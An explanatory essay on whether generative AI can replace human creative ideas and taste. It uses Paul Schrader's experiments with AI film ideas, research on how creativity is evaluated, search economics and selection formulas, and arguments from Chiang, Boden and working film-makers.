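# Whether AI can replace human taste and creative ideas

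## What creative ideas, taste and execution are

Generative AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a premise for a film in seconds and then draft the script. Whether they can replace writers and film-makers depends on what writers and film-makers contribute. They come up with ideas, decide which idea deserves years of work and other people's money, and turn that idea into a script and a film. An AI model might do one of these jobs well and another badly.

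Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver* for Martin Scorsese fifty years ago, recently asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. He described the results in a Guardian interview published on 21 November 2026, and Singh retold the story three days later in *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver*. Schrader liked five of the ideas, and he thought that three of them matched what he could have invented on his own. He chose one idea to develop, and the AI divided it into three acts and then into more than 40 scenes. Schrader then asked to see the first scene.

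It opens on a street at night, where the moon comes out between clouds and lights a BMW in front of a two-storey house, according to LiFO's *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026), a Greek report on the film that Schrader now plans to make with AI. By Singh's account, the economy of the stage direction alarmed Schrader, though an ordinary reader would find nothing alarming in it. "I got scared. I walked away from the table," he told The Guardian. A screenwriter has to give the director, the cinematographer and the production designer enough detail to picture the same thing, but one adjective too many gets in their way. This sentence ended about where Schrader would have ended it.

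A concept is a short statement of what a film or story will be about. Ideation means producing candidate concepts, selection means choosing which to keep, develop or drop, and execution means turning a concept into a finished script, story or film. Taste is the ability to tell better creative work from worse, and it shows in what people select and how they revise. In Schrader's experiment, the AI did the ideation and the execution of one scene, while Schrader did the selection. He also wrote the request, which was a larger contribution than it looks because the words "a Paul Schrader film" stand for half a century of his earlier choices.

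The jobs overlap more than these definitions suggest. *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* (2026) covers a May 2026 speech in which Schrader told a conference on AI in film that he normally needs four to six months to develop an idea. He spends that time testing concepts, discarding some and refining others until they either work or fail. So a human writer already does a great deal of selecting while coming up with ideas. Execution involves selection too, because whoever writes a stage direction decides what to leave out. That is probably why the ten ideas only delighted Schrader but the sentence about the BMW upset him. He could use his own judgement to pick from the ideas, whereas the sentence looked like the product of somebody else's.

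The story is limited evidence because it reports only Schrader's opinion of ten ideas, and he knew where they came from. Singh does not name the model. Schrader also has a stake, though it is hard to say which way it would bias him. He had said he was ready to make a film with an all-AI cast, according to AV Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie* of September 2026, which gives him a reason to be impressed, but his reputation gives him a reason not to be.

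Schrader's changing verdicts do not necessarily show that the model improved. In the May speech he called a single story outline that ChatGPT had written in his style "second-rate Schrader" (though already first-rate "NCIS", the long-running television procedural). By November three ideas were up to his own standard, but they were the best three of ten, which will usually beat a single attempt even if the model has not improved. Nor was his enthusiasm new, since ChatGPT's film ideas had already left him "stunned" in January 2025, as Perry (2025) reported in *Taxi Driver writer Paul Schrader asked ChatGPT for film ideas*.

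### Novelty and value

Most psychologists who study creativity hold that a creative work must be both new and valuable. *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* reports that Sarkar and Chakrabarti reviewed more than 200 definitions and found that the indicators fell into those two groups. Stein's early definition, quoted in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, requires a novel work to be "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying by a group" at some point in time.

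A definition of creativity that didn't require novelty would include a perfect forgery of the Mona Lisa, and one that didn't require value would include a page of random words. To exclude "original nonsense", one version of the definition in *The Language of Creativity* requires the work to have meaning for other people. Schrader's request puts novelty and value in tension. The outline he read aloud in May, "The Collection Agency", is about a lonely former anti-pornography crusader, now a debt collector, who breaks down over a younger cam girl. It sounded like a Schrader film, which made it a good answer to the request but a less original idea than it would have been if no Schrader films existed.

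Researchers still disagree about the second requirement. Many definitions say "useful", which suits an engineering problem but suits a symphony badly. *Creativity Is Optimal Novelty and Maximal Positive Affect* discusses "value" and "satisfaction" as replacements that fit the arts better. Others would weaken the requirement or drop it. *A new method for training creativity* contrasts the standard view with one in which usefulness can be incidental to creativity or even in tension with it. Most people outside universities treat "creative" as almost a synonym for "novel". Because definitions differ, two studies of the same AI-written stories could reach opposite verdicts if one scored how unusual the stories were and the other scored how good they were, and both could be reported as findings about "creativity".

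Whether an idea is novel also depends on what it is compared with. An idea can be new to the person who has it but familiar to everyone else. It can also look original on its own but be nearly the same as many others in a set. Researchers use the term "collective diversity" for how much the works in a set differ from one another, and they have to measure it separately from the originality of each work.

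A more basic complaint is that the standard definition covers only creative achievement, the moment when an observer recognises a result as original and effective. *Intelligence and Creativity* compares this to photographing a wave at its peak and missing the movement that produced it. The limitation is partly convenient for comparing people with machines, because judges can rate two film concepts without first settling what went on inside the writer or the model. But a rating of the finished concept doesn't measure Schrader's months of testing and refining.

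### Three ways of scoring an idea

The most direct method is to have a panel of judges rate each concept or story, typically on a numerical scale for originality, quality or both, and then average the ratings. Some studies use expert judges, who have professional or graduate training in writing, and others use lay judges, who are ordinary readers. In a blind evaluation, unlike Schrader's, the judges do not know whether a person or a machine produced the work.

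Careful design only partly removes the limits of judging panels. *CREATE* (2026), a test of how well language models find unexpected connections between things, gave its human raters a scale from 1 to 5 and written guidance on using it. The ratings still depended on whether the rater found a connection interesting, and the raters did not know every subject equally well. Similarly, a judge of film concepts who has never seen the film that an idea copies will call the idea original. Judges who read one concept at a time also cannot notice that the whole set shares a plot, so a panel can rate every concept highly even when collective diversity is poor.

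A second method comes from product research. Consumers read a short description of something that does not exist yet and say how likely they would be to buy it. This purchase intent is a measure of value, and it has the merit of coming from the people whose money is at issue. It is nearly silent on novelty, since a close copy of last year's success may score very well. It also costs the respondent nothing to say yes. For films the gap between the answer and the purchase is especially wide. Nobody buys a ticket to a concept. Between the one-sentence description and the cinema stand the script, the cast and the advertising, and a dull-sounding premise can survive all of that and become a fine film. (A taxi driver cannot sleep and grows angry with New York.)

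The third method takes people out of the scoring. Software converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two texts with embeddings a and b, a common measure of distance is

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average of d over every pair in a set gives a figure for collective diversity. The distance from one text to its nearest neighbour in a large collection gives a figure for that text's novelty. Some tests of individual creativity use the same arithmetic. In the Divergent Association Task, people name a set of words that are as unlike one another as possible, and the score is the distance between the words.

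Semantic distance is popular because it is easy to compute and gives the same result every time. Among humans, scores on word tests that use it correlate modestly with performance on tasks that call for ideas. According to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), nobody had properly established even that much for language models, although researchers had been giving them the tests for years. Other automatic measures include the Creativity Index, which checks how much of a text's phrasing already appears on the web. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared four metrics and found that they agreed poorly with one another and that each behaved differently across types of creative task. The strongest evidence against automatic measures comes from *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), in which human judges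 rated short stories on 11 dimensions and the automatically computed scores had almost no correlation with any of them.

Distance measures difference but not value, so random words score very well. It can also miss small differences that matter within a sentence. Adding one needless adjective to the description of the BMW would barely move the embedding, yet Schrader left the table because that adjective was absent. A sensible compromise is to require quality before measuring distance. For its showcase examples, *CREATE* kept only connections with a quality score of at least 3, then looked for those farthest from everything else the models had proposed. Scoring quality again requires a judge, with all the problems that judges bring.

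### How a language model produces a story idea

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As an invented example, suppose that after "The hero is a lonely" a model gives "priest" 60%, "driver" 30% and "locksmith" 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the most likely word is drawn more often. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give different answers. If the draw makes the hero a locksmith, the model computes every later score from text that includes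 the locksmith, and the result is a different film. The model learns to compute these scores in stages. It first learns to predict a very large amount of existing text. In post-training, developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, which makes such answers more probable. Many current models also write long working notes before they reply, where they can draft and drop ideas, so the ten ideas that Schrader saw were not necessarily the first ten.

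Unless it runs a web search, a chatbot does not read a writer's scripts when someone asks for an imitation. Schrader was therefore probably wrong when he told the conference in May that within a minute ChatGPT "had read everything I've ever written". Anything ChatGPT learned from his work, or from fifty years of reviews and interviews about it, it learned during training. Putting his name in the prompt makes text that resembles his more likely.

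### Four questions that need separate answers

People arguing about AI and creativity often switch between four questions without noticing. The evidence for each question comes from a different kind of comparison and applies to the particular model tested. Papers from 2026 often test models that are years old, and an old model's poor score is weak evidence about what a current model can do.

To test whether AI matches the average person, researchers give a model and a sample of ordinary people the same task and compare the results. This standard may be low, because few people have ever written a film concept and participants in an experiment usually have minutes to produce one. A model could easily meet it and still be of no interest to a studio, because studios don't commission work from the average person.

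Matching a skilled professional is a harder test, both to set up and to pass. Professionals don't work in ten-minute sessions, and a fair comparison would let them do the testing and discarding that Schrader describes. Averages can also mislead, because a studio makes very few of the ideas it hears and cares mostly about the best ones. Schrader's story addresses only this one of the four questions, and its evidence is a single professional's unblinded opinion.

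Testing whether AI helps weak creators means comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not. The model's quality alone does not determine whether it helps. Someone who could not tell which of Schrader's ten ideas were good, and so chose one at random, would have a three in ten chance of getting an idea at Schrader's level and a five in ten chance of getting one that Schrader did not think good. That person would then have to make more choices in each of the 40 scenes. But someone with no ideas at all might gain a great deal from a model that no professional would bother with.

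The last question is whether AI can judge creative work in addition to generating it. One can test this by comparing a model's choices among finished works or concepts with those of experts, or with what audiences later do. Writing useful criticism is a related skill. Perry reported that in January 2025 Schrader rated ChatGPT's notes on one of his scripts as good as or better than a film executive's. But notes on one script do not show that a model can pick the right script out of ten. Schrader could have asked the AI to rank its own ideas and compared its ranking with his, but in Singh's account he just chose among them himself.

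## How cheap ideas change the value of selection

Schrader asked for ten ideas and needed one. He spent only a little reading time on the nine he didn't use, so it hardly mattered how bad the worst ones were. Economists study problems like this as search, in which someone spends time or money inspecting each uncertain option and keeps only the best.

The classic treatment is Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In its opening example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product but will use only one. The safe technology will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The risky one has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safe technology is cheaper and quicker to develop and is worth far more on average, but the company should still develop the risky one first, because the expected gain from that order is slightly higher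 (56.3 against 55.9). If the risky technology fails, the company loses only the money and time spent on it and can still develop the safe one, so a wide spread of outcomes is an advantage. Weitzman also showed that when searching gets cheaper, a searcher should hold out for a better result.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) applied this view to brainstorming in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. They note that a film studio typically considers several hundred plot summaries and develops a few. Most organisations in that position would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 good ones. The number of ideas therefore matters, as do their average quality and how much their quality varies. The paper also accounts for people's ability to recognise the best idea. Weitzman's model assumes that opening a box reveals exactly what is inside, but someone who has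 read a film concept still has to guess how good it is.

### A formula for the chosen idea

Suppose that the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average m and standard deviation s. Somebody scores n ideas and takes the one with the highest score. The expected quality of that idea is

m + a · s · e(n),

where a is the correlation between the scores and true quality, and e(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winning score lies, on average, e(n) standard deviations above the average score. Part of that lead is the judge's error, so the idea's true quality is only a times as far above the average. A judge with a = 1 always finds the best idea. A judge with a = 0 might as well draw lots, and gets m however many ideas there are.

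In a made-up example, a writer can come up with 10 ideas, with m = 0 and s = 1. An AI model can produce 100 ideas that are slightly better on average but less varied, with m = 0.3 and s = 0.7. A writer with good taste (a = 0.8) who picks from their own 10 ideas gets 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23. Picking from the model's 100 ideas, the same writer gets 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.70. A writer with poor taste (a = 0.3) gets only 0.83 from the model's ideas, less than the writer with good taste gets from their own 10.

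So far the example treats the model's ideas as independent draws, which is generous to the model. Girotra and colleagues point out that ideas with similar content are likely to be of similar quality. If the qualities of any two ideas in a batch have correlation r, a share r of the variance is common to the whole batch. Choosing within the batch can't do anything about that share, because every idea rises or falls with it. Only the remaining 1 − r gives the judge something to choose between, so a perfect judge can expect

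m + s · √(1 − r) · e(n).

At r = 0.5, a perfect judge gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.71 × 2.51 = 1.54 from the model's 100 ideas, the same as from the writer's own 10. The similarity among the model's ideas cancels the whole advantage of having ten times as many ideas with a higher average. For an imperfect judge, the second term is again multiplied by a, provided that a measures how well the judge distinguishes between ideas within the batch.

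| Source of ideas (illustrative) | Poor taste (a = 0.3) | Good taste (a = 0.8) | Perfect taste (a = 1) | Good minus poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own 10 | 0.46 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| Model's 100, independent | 0.83 | 1.70 | 2.06 | 0.88 |
| Model's 100, r = 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.54 | 0.62 |

A normal distribution may understate the value of the best idea in film, where a few hits can earn far more than everything else. The appendix to Girotra and colleagues' paper uses a broader family of distributions, including some in which the value of the best idea keeps growing as a power of n, the number of ideas. Under a normal distribution, that growth soon slows. Going from 10 ideas to 100 adds 0.97 to e(n), and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73.

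### Plausible values for the numbers

For simple consumer products, the model's ideas are probably better than in the example. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4 in May 2023, all for things a college student might buy for under $50. College-age consumers gave the students' ideas an average purchase probability of 40%. GPT-4's ideas averaged 46%, or 49% when the prompt included examples of successful ideas. The two sets of scores had similar spreads, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the best 40 ideas.

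If both sets were normally distributed with the same spread, that count would put GPT-4's average about one standard deviation above the students'. Someone with no taste who picked one of its ideas at random could then expect 1.00, not far below the 1.23 that the writer with good taste gets from ten ideas of their own.

The average AI idea can also be much worse than the average human one. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-written economics papers with human ones and found that idea quality accounted for about 71% of the humans' advantage and execution for 29%. Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both. Dorm-room gadgets and economics papers are both very different from film, but the contrast between them is a reason to distrust any general claim that good ideas, and not just weak ones, have become easy to produce.

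The example may also overstate how well people judge ideas. Girotra and colleagues had 44 students, in groups of four, think up products for a sports or home-goods manufacturer and then rank their five best ideas. Panels of MBA students and potential customers rated all 443 ideas separately. The correlation between the groups' rankings and the panels' ratings was between 0.08 and 0.18, lower than even the "poor taste" case in the example. In the more productive arrangement, members worked alone for ten minutes before they met. The five best ideas from those groups averaged 6.0 out of 10 for business value, but the five that the groups picked averaged 4.6. All their ideas together averaged 4.8, so the groups, who spent half an hour generating ideas and five minutes selecting them, chose no better than they would have at random.

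These students were judging their own ideas, and Girotra and colleagues suspect that people judge an idea less accurately when they have helped produce it or watched it develop. If so, people might choose better among a machine's ideas than among their own, and a would rise when the ideas came from AI.

The value of selection could also fall. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that having too many ideas to judge pushes tired evaluators towards rules of thumb that count against unfamiliar ideas. In the example, if reading 100 ideas tired the good judge enough to cut their accuracy from 0.8 to 0.53, the model's ideas would be worth no more to that judge than ten home-made ones.

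De Freitas and colleagues also expect fluent AI prose to inflate an idea's scores regardless of its quality. Kornish and Jones (2021) provide some support, finding that people rate ideas higher when they are expressed in more words. But when Terwiesch and colleagues tested the effect of AI prose by having GPT-4 rewrite the students' 200 ideas in its own style, the ideas got longer and purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The students were trained in pitching, so AI rewriting might raise scores more for weaker writers. For now, the reading load seems the more serious problem.

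### Does taste become the scarce skill?

Many people claim that once anyone can generate anything, the valuable skill is knowing what is good. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) argues that as the ability to generate content spreads, the ability to evaluate and refine it becomes more important. Economists call two things complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other. On this view, human taste and easily generated ideas are complements.

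According to the formula, improving a judge's accuracy by a small amount raises the expected quality of the chosen idea by s · √(1 − r) · e(n) times that amount. So taste becomes more valuable if s · √(1 − r) · e(n) is larger for the new pool of ideas than for the old one. The average m doesn't affect the value of taste, because even a judge with no taste can expect an idea of average quality.

If the ideas in each set are independent, the figure is 1.54 for the writer's own ten ideas and 1.76 for the model's hundred. Taste therefore gains only about 14% in value from a tenfold increase in ideas. The gain disappears when r reaches about 0.23, and above that the model makes taste less valuable than it was before. The last column of the table shows the same reversal, with good taste worth 0.88 when the ideas are independent but 0.62 when r is 0.5.

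So the claim can fail even if machines never learn to judge anything. With very similar ideas, AI helps the person with poor taste more (0.46 to 0.67) than the person with good taste (1.23 to 1.29), because there is little left to choose between. With independent ideas the person with good taste gains more. Whether AI widens or narrows the gap between strong and weak creators thus depends heavily on how alike its ideas are in quality, a number that nobody has measured for film concepts. (Semantic distance is only a rough guide to it.)

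The popular claim also assumes that humans will keep doing the judging. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) considers what happens if they don't. Jev is a model that TypeSafe AI sells for quick, structured decisions such as scoring, ranking and routing. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, the economist who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Hill hypothesises that cheap machine evaluation would lead organisations to evaluate far more than they do now, for example by scoring a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. Hill offers no data for this conceptual argument and treats TypeSafe's performance figures as a vendor's claims.

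Hill also reviews several other accounts from 2026, which disagree about what becomes scarce. Cao and colleagues think that production becomes abundant while coherent evaluation stays scarce, which is close to the popular claim. Lovén thinks that competent-looking selection and ranking become abundant too, leaving legitimacy and authentic provenance scarce. West and Cosimano think the scarce thing is accountable action when nobody can know the outcome. A studio could agree with them and still have little use for human taste. It would need somebody to approve the budget and take the blame, but that person could follow the machine's ranking.

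Adding a machine judge to the formula makes the disagreement easier to pin down. Let b be the correlation between the machine's scores and true quality, and ρ the correlation between the machine's scores and the person's. The best weighted combination of the two sets of scores has a correlation R with true quality, given by

R² = (a² + b² − 2abρ) / (1 − ρ²).

If a = ρb, then R equals b and the person adds nothing. The person's scores may still be fairly accurate, but the machine's scores already contain all of their useful information. If a is higher than ρb, the person still contributes, though perhaps not much. Suppose the person and the machine both have an accuracy of 0.8 and make unrelated errors, so that ρ = 0.64. Their combined accuracy is 0.88. With the model's 100 independent ideas, adding the person to the machine judge raises the expected quality of the choice by about 0.15. Without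 a machine judge, the same person's taste raised it by 1.40, so that taste has lost roughly nine-tenths of its value even though it is as accurate as before.

A machine judge can choose as well as a person with better taste, because it can read more ideas. With b = 0.6 and 1,000 independent ideas, the machine's choice has an expected quality of 1.66, close to the 1.70 of a person with good taste who reads 100. With 10,000 ideas, the machine gets 1.92. This advantage depends on the extra ideas being different from the earlier ones. It also leaves the person the job of reading the machine's shortlist.

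Adding more AI judges provides less information than adding independent ones. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. If each judge had an accuracy of 0.3, averaging nine independent judges would raise it to 0.69, but averaging two would raise it to only 0.41. Kohli's tasks were not necessarily creative, but the result suggests that a studio using nine AI judges would get mostly redundant opinions.

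In film, the human standard that AI has to beat may not be high. *From Story Line to Box Office* (2007) describes the decision to fund a script as largely guesswork based on experts' experience and intuition. Its statistical model, which used only the text of scripts, significantly improved a studio's return on investment in a test on films held back from its training, fifteen years before ChatGPT. The industry also pools human judgement. The Black List, which Luo, Macher and Wahlen (2021) studied, ranks unproduced scripts each year using anonymous nominations from film executives. Pooling improves selection without any machine, as long as the executives don't all make the same mistakes.

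### How much the concept matters to the result

Choosing well among ideas is worth little if execution alone decides whether they succeed. Kornish and Ulrich, in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (2014), tested whether the initial idea affects sales, using data from Quirky, a website where the public proposed household products and the company developed the best of them. The study covered 160 products that had gone on sale, as Bettencourt recounts in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (2017). Consumers who did not know the products rated the proposals on purchase intent, and proposals that scored one standard deviation higher went on to sell about 50% more.

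That is a large effect, especially because every product in the sample had already beaten most of the hundred or more ideas that members submitted each week. But it is a correlation, and Quirky may have put more effort into the ideas it liked best.

The study also found that the consumers' ratings predicted sales better than those of experts in product development, and that a sample of only 20 consumers gave reliable predictions. In that market, good selection costs about as much as surveying 20 people. Even if selection becomes more valuable when ideas are easy to produce, people with taste don't get the money if a small panel of shoppers can do the job.

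Films depend more on execution than kitchen gadgets do, and the market for film ideas reflects this. In *When to Sell Your Idea*, Luo (2011) modelled the value of a film project as the sum of four parts: what the buyer expects from the writer's record, what the writer privately knows about the idea, the uncertain quality of the idea and the uncertain quality of the script. A writer can sell the storyline as a pitch or write the whole script first. Luo examined 1,638 original film ideas that sold in Hollywood between 1998 and 2003. Only 12% became released films, with a rate of 15% for finished scripts and 9% for pitches.

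Among writers with at least two major credits in the previous five years, films sold as finished scripts earned at least 60% more at the US box office than films sold as pitches, other things being equal. Luo argues that established writers turn their best ideas into scripts themselves, because they can capture more of the value that way, and pitch the rest. The published version of *When to Sell Your Idea* also concludes that experienced sellers sell "worse ideas sooner and better ideas later". If that is right, professional screenwriters can tell their good ideas from their weaker ones, which Girotra and colleagues' students could barely do. The evidence is thin, though, because only 197 of the films had been released and writers without a recent major credit made most of the sales.

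Buyers are reluctant to hear pitches at all from writers without a track record, because a meeting takes time and exposes the buyer to later accusations of theft. Still, about 41% of sales by writers with no recent major credit were pitches. Luo suspects that buyers knew more about those writers than their credits showed. No Film School's *Finishing a Draft Is More Important Than Telling People Your Idea* says that an idea "is not going to knock down doors" but a finished script will.

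AI could undermine that advice. In Luo's model, buyers are always willing to read a finished script because, relative to what each side stands to gain, writing it takes more effort than reading it. Writers therefore finish only the scripts they believe in, and a finished script is a sign that its writer thought the idea was worth months of work. If AI can draft the script in minutes, a finished script no longer shows this, yet it takes just as long to read. Buyers would then have good reason to treat an unknown writer's script as they now treat an unknown writer's pitch.

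## Arguments over whether a machine can originate or have taste

Many writers and film-makers think that a machine cannot originate anything, or cannot know whether what it has produced is any good. An economist can treat an AI model as one more supplier whose ideas vary in quality around an average, but these critics think that this overlooks both problems, and that generating more ideas would fix neither.

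### Chiang's argument from choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) starts from the premise that art results from making many choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. Chiang thinks it can do this by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one writer. He considers neither result interesting art, because the first is bland and the second is derivative.

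Chiang also holds that small choices matter as much as large ones. He doubts that a good thriller would stay as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with a synonymous one. Aaron Sorkin gives an example from *The Social Network* in No Film School's *Aaron Sorkin Explains What AI Gets Wrong About Storytelling* (2026). The real Mark Zuckerberg drank beer in his dorm room while writing a blog post, but Sorkin's script gave him vodka and orange juice. When the director, David Fincher, wanted to change the drink back to beer, Sorkin argued that a student who opens a beer may just be thirsty, whereas one who pours vodka means to get drunk.

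But a bad story of ten thousand words also takes ten thousand choices, and readers judge the story without counting them. Chiang's argument therefore depends heavily on his account of how the program makes the choices the user leaves to it, and that account is partly wrong. A language model draws one word at a time from candidates such as "priest" and "locksmith" and doesn't average them. It does draw likely words more often, so its writing can easily be conventional. Finding out how conventional requires measurement, and Chiang's verdict that ChatGPT's fiction was "terrible" applied to the models of 2024.

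People who use AI also make choices by rejecting what it gives them. Chiang's own example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and revised them repeatedly to get the 20 he exhibited. Chiang is willing to call someone with that much control over the result an artist.

The number of choices Miller made depends on how they are counted. If every image he kept or dropped counts as one, he made 100,000, enough for ten short stories. But nearly all of those decisions were "no". There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to pick 20 images from 100,000, and specifying one of them takes about 271 yes-or-no answers, or bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter. By that estimate, Miller's final selection contained about as much information as 54 words, although this leaves out the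 revisions he used to steer the later images. Schrader's choice of one idea from ten comes to 3.3 bits, less than an average word. Because the total can equal ten stories or one paragraph, the number of choices is probably a poor guide to what made the pictures good.

Chiang's argument is also weaker against concepts than against finished stories. A film concept might be 25 words long, so by Chiang's count, a person who types a hundred-word request has already made more choices than the concept contains. Chiang could answer that this only shows that a concept is worth little by itself, since he thinks the artistry lies in the relation between large choices and small ones. Kornish and Ulrich found that better raw ideas led to better sales, which is some evidence against that answer, at least for household products.

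Two replies to Chiang appeared within days. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, thought that AI art was real but not revolutionary. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI wrote poor poetry but denied that the technology itself ruled out good art. He found it puzzling that models so capable in other areas had made so little artistic progress. Oliver's position seems better, because a problem with how models are trained might be solvable.

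In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Center for Digital Humanities, Princeton, 2025), Chiang still found it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, arguing that a writer's medium is sentences, which take only pencil and paper to write. He contrasted this with film, where the budget determines what is possible. That difference leaves room for AI in film production. In *AI didn’t ruin these films. It made them possible* (2026), Thorbecke describes going to an AI film festival expecting slop and being surprised by how much humanity was on the screen. This is one columnist's reaction to films that people made with AI, so it supports AI as a tool but is little evidence of whether AI can originate ideas.

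Chiang's other argument is about intention, and better prose would not answer it. He argues that language requires an intention to communicate and that ChatGPT has none, so when it produces the words "I'm happy to see you", nobody has told you anything. He cites a Google advertisement in which a father uses the company's AI to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Even a clumsy fan letter matters because a child meant it.

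Chiang's objection is convincing for fan letters but less so for film concepts, because writers have always taken premises from sources that weren't intended as premises, such as dreams and court records. The intention comes from the person who decides that the premise is worth a film. If nobody makes that decision, and a machine also writes and makes the film, the objection applies in full.

### Whether models only recombine

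Uproxx reported that Sorkin made another common argument at a conference in 2023. He said a computer that has taken in a "zillion" successful screenplays can produce something similar, but it didn't write those screenplays. The argument depends on two premises: that a model's output comes entirely from existing works, and that nothing made this way is original. If the second premise is true, it also casts doubt on the originality of human writers, who draw on existing works too.

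In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of having a new idea. Combination joins familiar but previously unconnected ideas, as when Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Exploration finds new possibilities within an existing style, whose rules are mostly unstated. Transformation changes or drops one of those rules, which allows ideas that were previously impossible. For example, Kekulé could think of benzene as a ring only after dropping chemists' assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms.

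Most film concepts need only combination and exploration, so a test of originality that excluded recombination would exclude most Hollywood films. The makers of *Alien* are said to have pitched it as "*Jaws* in space". "The Collection Agency", ChatGPT's outline about a debt collector and a cam girl, explores a kind of story that Schrader had already established. Boden thinks that the vast majority of what professional artists and scientists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time on it.

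When film-makers do break rules, they often break them in how they tell the story. *The Blair Witch Project* has an old premise, young people lost in haunted woods, but its characters hold the cameras. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) also links transformation to plot twists. That seems generous, since thriller audiences expect a twist and a writer who supplies one is following the rules.

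Boden argues that combination is the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. Any program can put two ideas side by side, but few of the pairs have a point, and seeing it takes a lot of cultural knowledge. Macbeth's image of sleep as a knitter works because the knitter is mending something, as sleep mends a worried mind. JAPE, a joke-writing program of the 1990s with a network of some 30,000 linked word entries, produced "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." In 2009 no AI system had anything like an adult's stock of concepts. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, because their training text covers many subjects, including knitting, insomnia and *Macbeth*.

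The remaining difficulty is selection. Boden observed in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that it is relatively easy to make a program transform its own rules, but hard to state human aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to choose among the results. Karl Sims wrote a program that could nest one set of image-making rules inside another, and its pictures often looked nothing like the ones that came before them. People who tried to steer it towards particular colours or shapes were soon disappointed, because unwanted features kept appearing. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, and got images that he could not have imagined but that still looked like his work.

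*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into separate reasoning operations for language models. One of these operations changes the rules that define an acceptable solution, so a user can tell a model to break rules but still has to find out whether the result is worth having.

A better version of Sorkin's argument concerns where writers get their material. Someone who drives a taxi for a winter will see things that nobody has recorded, and a model can't find those by searching the web. This is a real advantage, but a writer whose ideas come from other films has given it up.

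### Whether taste needs a life

Working creators tend to make this point about taste as well as material. Sorkin said in an October 2026 interview that AI stories will fail because the machine has never lived. In *Kathleen Kennedy on the shortfalls of AI*, Newbold reports that Kennedy, a producer and former president of Lucasfilm, told a summit held by the AI company Runway that taste is "life experiences" and education. She said the best directors had studied art. In Wharton's *AI, Taste, and the Future of Creativity*, the advertising executive David Droga insists that taste is "a real thing" and calls understanding, context and emotional connection "still human terrain". But he concedes more to AI than the others do, since he thinks much professional creative work is formulaic and that losing this "mediocre middle" might not be a bad thing.

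Predicting a reaction doesn't always require sharing it, which weakens the argument that a model can't know what will move people because it has no life and feels nothing. Studio executives in their fifties choose films for teenagers. The statistical model in *From Story Line to Box Office* improved a studio's returns without any feelings about the scripts. According to *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), language models can predict people's aesthetic ratings better than chance without special training for the task. That is a low standard, but models could not meet it if judging at all required having a life. A machine also seems able to satisfy the half of Kennedy's claim that concerns education.

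Another objection is that taste cannot be put into words, so a machine cannot learn it from text. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects statements of this view, including the historian Carlo Ginzburg's description of connoisseurship and similar skills as "mute forms of knowledge". This was a serious problem for programs that needed explicit rules, but it is less serious for a model that learns from people's choices, because people can choose consistently between two stories without being able to explain why.

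Lived experience may give people a way to judge something unprecedented. A person who reads a very strange script can notice that they are crying. A model has to extrapolate from records of how people reacted to other works, and the stranger the script, the less those records help. If Sorkin and Kennedy are right, machine judges should fall furthest behind human ones on the most unusual work, though they might do well on familiar work, such as the eleventh film in a franchise.

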